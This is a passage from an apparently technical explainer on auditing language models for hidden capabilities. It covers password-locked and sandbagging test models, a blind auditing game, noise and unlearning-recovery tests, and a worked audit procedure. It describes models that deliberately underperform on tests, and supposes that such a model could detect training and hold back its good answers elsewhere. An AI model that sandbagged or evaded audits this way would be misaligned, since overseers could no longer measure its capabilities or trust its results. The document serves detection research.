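$$0.999^{640} \approx 0.53,$$

so more than half of the early rounds would give the training nothing useful to reinforce. A few demonstrations from a model of middling ability often helped, because reinforcement learning then had some successes to build on.

Hofstätter and colleagues tested elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a second kind of test model that was more resistant to elicitation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could bring out the hidden capabilities, while steering failed on the more resistant models. Deep causal transcoding, the search for steering vectors described earlier, recovered 32% of the gap in a password-locked mathematics model. The models and tasks differ, but the results so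 far favour training when the auditor has good demonstrations.

### A blind test with honest models mixed in

In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew that the models were locked, but an auditor has to decide whether a model is hiding anything at all. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well people could do this. A red team built five models, and a blue team had to determine which were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the models had been made.

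A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. An honest model had to score within five points of the model it came from, but the red team could give it odd habits that might look suspicious.

Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on a wide range of tests. Oak underperformed only on security puzzles, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. Of the other three models, Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

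The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and examining activations. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely it thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
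| Oak | Sandbagging on security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly before training and two afterwards. Before training, it declared Cedar the only model fit for deployment. It was almost certain that Yew was sandbagging because it expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, although it had an openly labelled copy of Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. The team's confidence percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required extreme confidence to win.

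The blue team caught Cedar by training it on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. The team trained it for many passes over that solution and kept the version of Cedar that scored best. Cedar then scored higher on each test than it did with its password, and it improved most where it had been underperforming most.

The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time before it could train on the security puzzles. When the researchers did this training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. That would be about 270% of the gap between Oak's scores with and without the password, so the training must have done more than unlock the hidden capability.

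Training Oak on other tests did not improve its performance on the security puzzles. Cedar's lock did respond to such training, much as the locks of Greenblatt and colleagues had. An auditor therefore can't rely on demonstrations from a related subject. A gain that carries over from another subject doesn't prove sandbagging either, since one programming example raised the honest Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points.

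### What counts as a false alarm

Training on one demonstration also raised Baobab's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 10 points. The blue team wrongly took this as a sign of sandbagging, but it could reasonably count as evidence of a latent capability. One solved question is unlikely to teach a model enough science to gain 10 points, so Baobab could probably already answer these questions but didn't under ordinary prompts. Some of the gain may be luck, since the blue team kept the best of many training passes.

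Noughts and crosses gave a different kind of false alarm. Most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The demonstration had taught them the answer. An opponent that varied its moves would have prevented this.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. They recommend that developers train a model on the task itself before measuring its dangerous capabilities. This gives a more realistic estimate of what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score.

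The other methods in the game were less useful. Linear classifiers trained to detect deception in the activations gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but Baobab's double negatives also produced high readings. Training the models not to refuse requests did not improve their test scores, though it had worked in some earlier studies.

The game was small, with five models and one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3 70B. In an easier trial round with unmodified honest models, the blue team raised no false alarms. The odd habits the red team gave the honest models therefore probably made them look more suspicious than they would in an ordinary audit.

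### Noise compared with one demonstration

Taylor and colleagues tested weight noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They added low-rank noise and measured its effect with Tice and colleagues' improvement ratio, which is the best score with noise divided by the score without it.

The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed normally, with reported spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If these spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen normal task only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

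Tice and colleagues had found much larger ratios, including a fivefold rise in one password-locked model. The starting score explains part of the difference, since a model that already scores 50% by imitating a weaker but fairly capable model can't more than double its score. An auditor should therefore report the gain in percentage points as well as the ratio.

Adding noise also takes many runs, because the auditor has to try several noise strengths and random seeds. For sandbagging models like these, one good demonstration takes less compute and reveals far more. Noise is still an option when the auditor can grade answers but has no demonstrations. The studies of curvature and posterior sampling report no comparable result.

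### Facts that a model was supposed to forget

Unlearning provides another kind of test model. Developers use it to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but the training may only hide that knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether the knowledge is removed or hidden, using facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Deeb and Roger applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest.

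This design largely avoids teaching the model the answers it is tested on. Retraining a model on the year of one event should not teach it the year of another, so if it gets the remaining years right, the information must still have been in its weights. Gröger and colleagues similarly held out letters of the lookup table in their experiments.

Deeb and Roger measured the recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

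For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, so the methods had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% on questions with four options and the unlearned model recovers to 52.8%. The recovery rate is 88%, but if we subtract the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, the model has recovered 79% of the original's knowledge. The conclusion still holds after this correction, though calculating an exact figure would require the raw scores.

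Deeb and Roger also taught a model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied the same unlearning methods. This time, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so retraining recovered little or nothing with those two.

The low rate doesn't prove that the birthdays were gone. If each fact were hidden by a separate mechanism in a different part of the network, retraining on other facts might not bring it back. The test also works only for facts that are independent of each other, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent parts.

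### Whether planted capabilities resemble natural ones

The results for birthdays and historical events show that planted knowledge can behave differently from knowledge learned in pretraining. A developer who tested unlearning only on invented birthdays would have greatly overestimated how well two of the methods worked on pretrained facts.

Password-locked models may instead make the test too easy. Their skill is largely natural, but the lock is artificial and may be easier to undo than a natural obstacle. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models can follow one simple rule, whereas a capability might stay hidden in a natural model for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. They also trained the strong behaviour into each model along with the lock, which probably made it easier to elicit. A natural capability may take many more demonstrations.

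A model that deliberately underperforms might also adapt to the auditor's methods. It could do well when it detected that it was in training and keep underperforming elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid producing the good answers that training is meant to reinforce. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on test models whose hidden capabilities are easy to elicit is weak evidence about more capable future models.

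Some natural cases will probably be easier. Many accidental obstacles, such as an unusual answer format, are simple enough that one demonstration removes them. A model that has to work out when to underperform may do so in its written reasoning, where an auditor can read it. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so an auditor could not catch it by reading their reasoning.

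Tests on planted capabilities are still necessary, because nobody knows of enough natural cases to measure a detection rate. These tests work best as a minimum requirement. If a method fails them, there is little reason to be confident that it can find natural capabilities, and even if it passes, its detection rate for natural cases is still uncertain.

### What a verdict is worth

An auditor's verdict depends on how likely a hidden capability was before the audit, as well as on the quality of the method. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden capability of the kind in question. The method detects 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

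| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden capability | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No hidden capability | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 flagged models, 80 have the capability, so a positive result raises the probability from 10% to 47%. Of the 830 cleared models, 20 have it, so a negative result lowers the probability to 2.4%.

Now suppose that the 80% came from planted capabilities and that the method detects only 30% of natural ones. It then misses 70 of the 100 models and still clears 810 of the others. The probability after a negative result is

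$$\frac{70}{70 + 810} \approx 8\%,$$

which is barely lower than the 10% before the audit. A positive result now raises the probability to only 25%.

Repeating the audit may not help much, because two audits that use the same demonstrations and the same kind of training will tend to miss the same models. If the audits were fully independent, two negative results at a detection rate of 30% would lower the probability that the model has the capability to about 6%. The real improvement would be smaller because the audits overlap.

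The detection rate is uncertain when there are few test models. Training on the right task exposed both of the sandbagging models in the final round of the auditing game (counting the later experiment on Oak). A method that detects only 22% of such models would still find both about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a method detects at least 80% of planted capabilities, an auditor would have to find 14 out of 14. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 10%, the auditor would have to test 29 honest models and get no alarms.

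### How to read a negative result

A negative result applies only to the tasks in the audit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluations as lower bounds on capability, because a model may do better in real use than on the test. An audit with no questions about a subject provides almost no evidence about that subject.

The search may also have been too weak. Earlier sections described several causes, including a badly chosen learning rate, too few trained parameters, and too few random copies of the model. Some researchers worry that a model might deliberately interfere with its own training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises concerns about more ordinary failures. A model might do a task best in a way humans don't, so training it to imitate human demonstrations would make it worse. Fine-tuning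 might also need more examples than the auditor has, or fail to converge in networks with a very different architecture.

These problems are worst when a capability exceeds the auditor's own, because the auditor can't write a good demonstration and may not recognize a right answer. A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as mathematics or coding, but reinforcement learning on them still requires the model to succeed occasionally. In theory, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of its weights would find.

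Redwood Research sets a limit on risk by asking who could bring the capability out. The developer replaces the people and models it doesn't trust with "bounding adversaries", testers who are at least as dangerous. If these testers fail, the developer has some reason to expect that the real users will fail too.

This argument is harder to make for published weights. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* acknowledges that a developer probably can't find testers who match the entire machine-learning research community, and that training methods may improve after the release. The post suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the evaluation as conditions change, so a negative result should be reported with its date.

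### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor has the weights of a model with seven billion parameters and wants to know whether it has a hidden ability in chemistry. They have 1,216 questions with worked answers. They use 16 as demonstrations, 200 to choose between settings, and 1,000 for the final scores.

Before testing the model, the auditor prepares the controls. A colleague makes 14 copies of the model, locks each on a subject in which it does well, then mixes the copies with ten models of similar size that have not been locked and removes the labels. The auditor also trains the model under audit on wrong answers to the same questions, to see how much training of any kind would raise its score.

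The auditor then works through the procedures in order, starting with those that take the least work and reveal the most. The table gives the number of answers the model has to generate at each step, including 1,000 for that step's final score.

| Step | What the auditor does | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Prompting | Tries ten prompts on 200 questions each, with greedy decoding, and grades only the answer itself | 3,000 |
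| 2. Demonstrations | Trains on one demonstration and then on 16, with seven learning rates and three seeds | 9,400 |
| 3. Steering vectors | Finds 512 vectors without labels and tries each on 32 questions | 17,384 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | Runs 50 rounds of 640 answers | 33,000 |
| 5. Random noise | Tries 300 noisy copies on 200 questions each | 61,000 |

If the auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning, they should test it first.

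The total is about 124,000 answers. If a graphics processor produces ten answers a second, this takes about three and a half hours, plus training time. Running every step on all 24 comparison models would take up to 83 hours, so most of the computation goes into the controls. People's time may cost more than the computation. In the auditing game, the blue team had 48 person-hours per model and still didn't do the one training run that would have exposed Oak. An auditor with little time should therefore train on every task in question before reading transcripts.

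The auditor fixes the stopping rule in advance. They stop when a step raises the final score by more than it did in any honest model, and by more than training on wrong answers did. They then repeat that step with a different seed and, if it uses demonstrations, with different demonstrations. If no step succeeds, they stop after the fifth. They report a negative result only if the same sequence found most of the planted capabilities, and otherwise report the audit as inconclusive. Each extra step is another chance for a false alarm, so the auditor has to measure the false-alarm rate for the whole sequence.

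Suppose the model scores 34% with the best prompt and 58% after training on one demonstration. The honest models gained at most 10 points from one demonstration, and training on a wrong answer raised this model's score to only 36%. One solved problem can't contain the chemistry needed for hundreds of unrelated questions, so the model must already have had the ability. If the gain had required thousands of demonstrations, the auditor would also need to measure excess description length or plot the gain against the number of trained parameters.

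The report could then read:

> The model's accuracy on 1,000 new chemistry questions rose from 34% to 58% after it was trained on one worked answer. None of the ten comparison models gained more than 10 points from the same training. The model has substantially more ability in chemistry than it shows under ordinary prompting, but the audit did not establish why.

If all five steps had failed, the auditor would need to describe the search and its limits:

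> The audit found no hidden ability in chemistry as of October 2026. The same procedures found 12 of 14 abilities planted in copies of this model and raised one false alarm on ten models with no planted ability. If the chance of a hidden ability was 10% before the audit, it is now about 2%, assuming natural abilities are as easy to find as planted ones. If the procedures find only 30% of natural abilities, the chance is about 8%. The audit did not cover other subjects or stronger elicitation methods.
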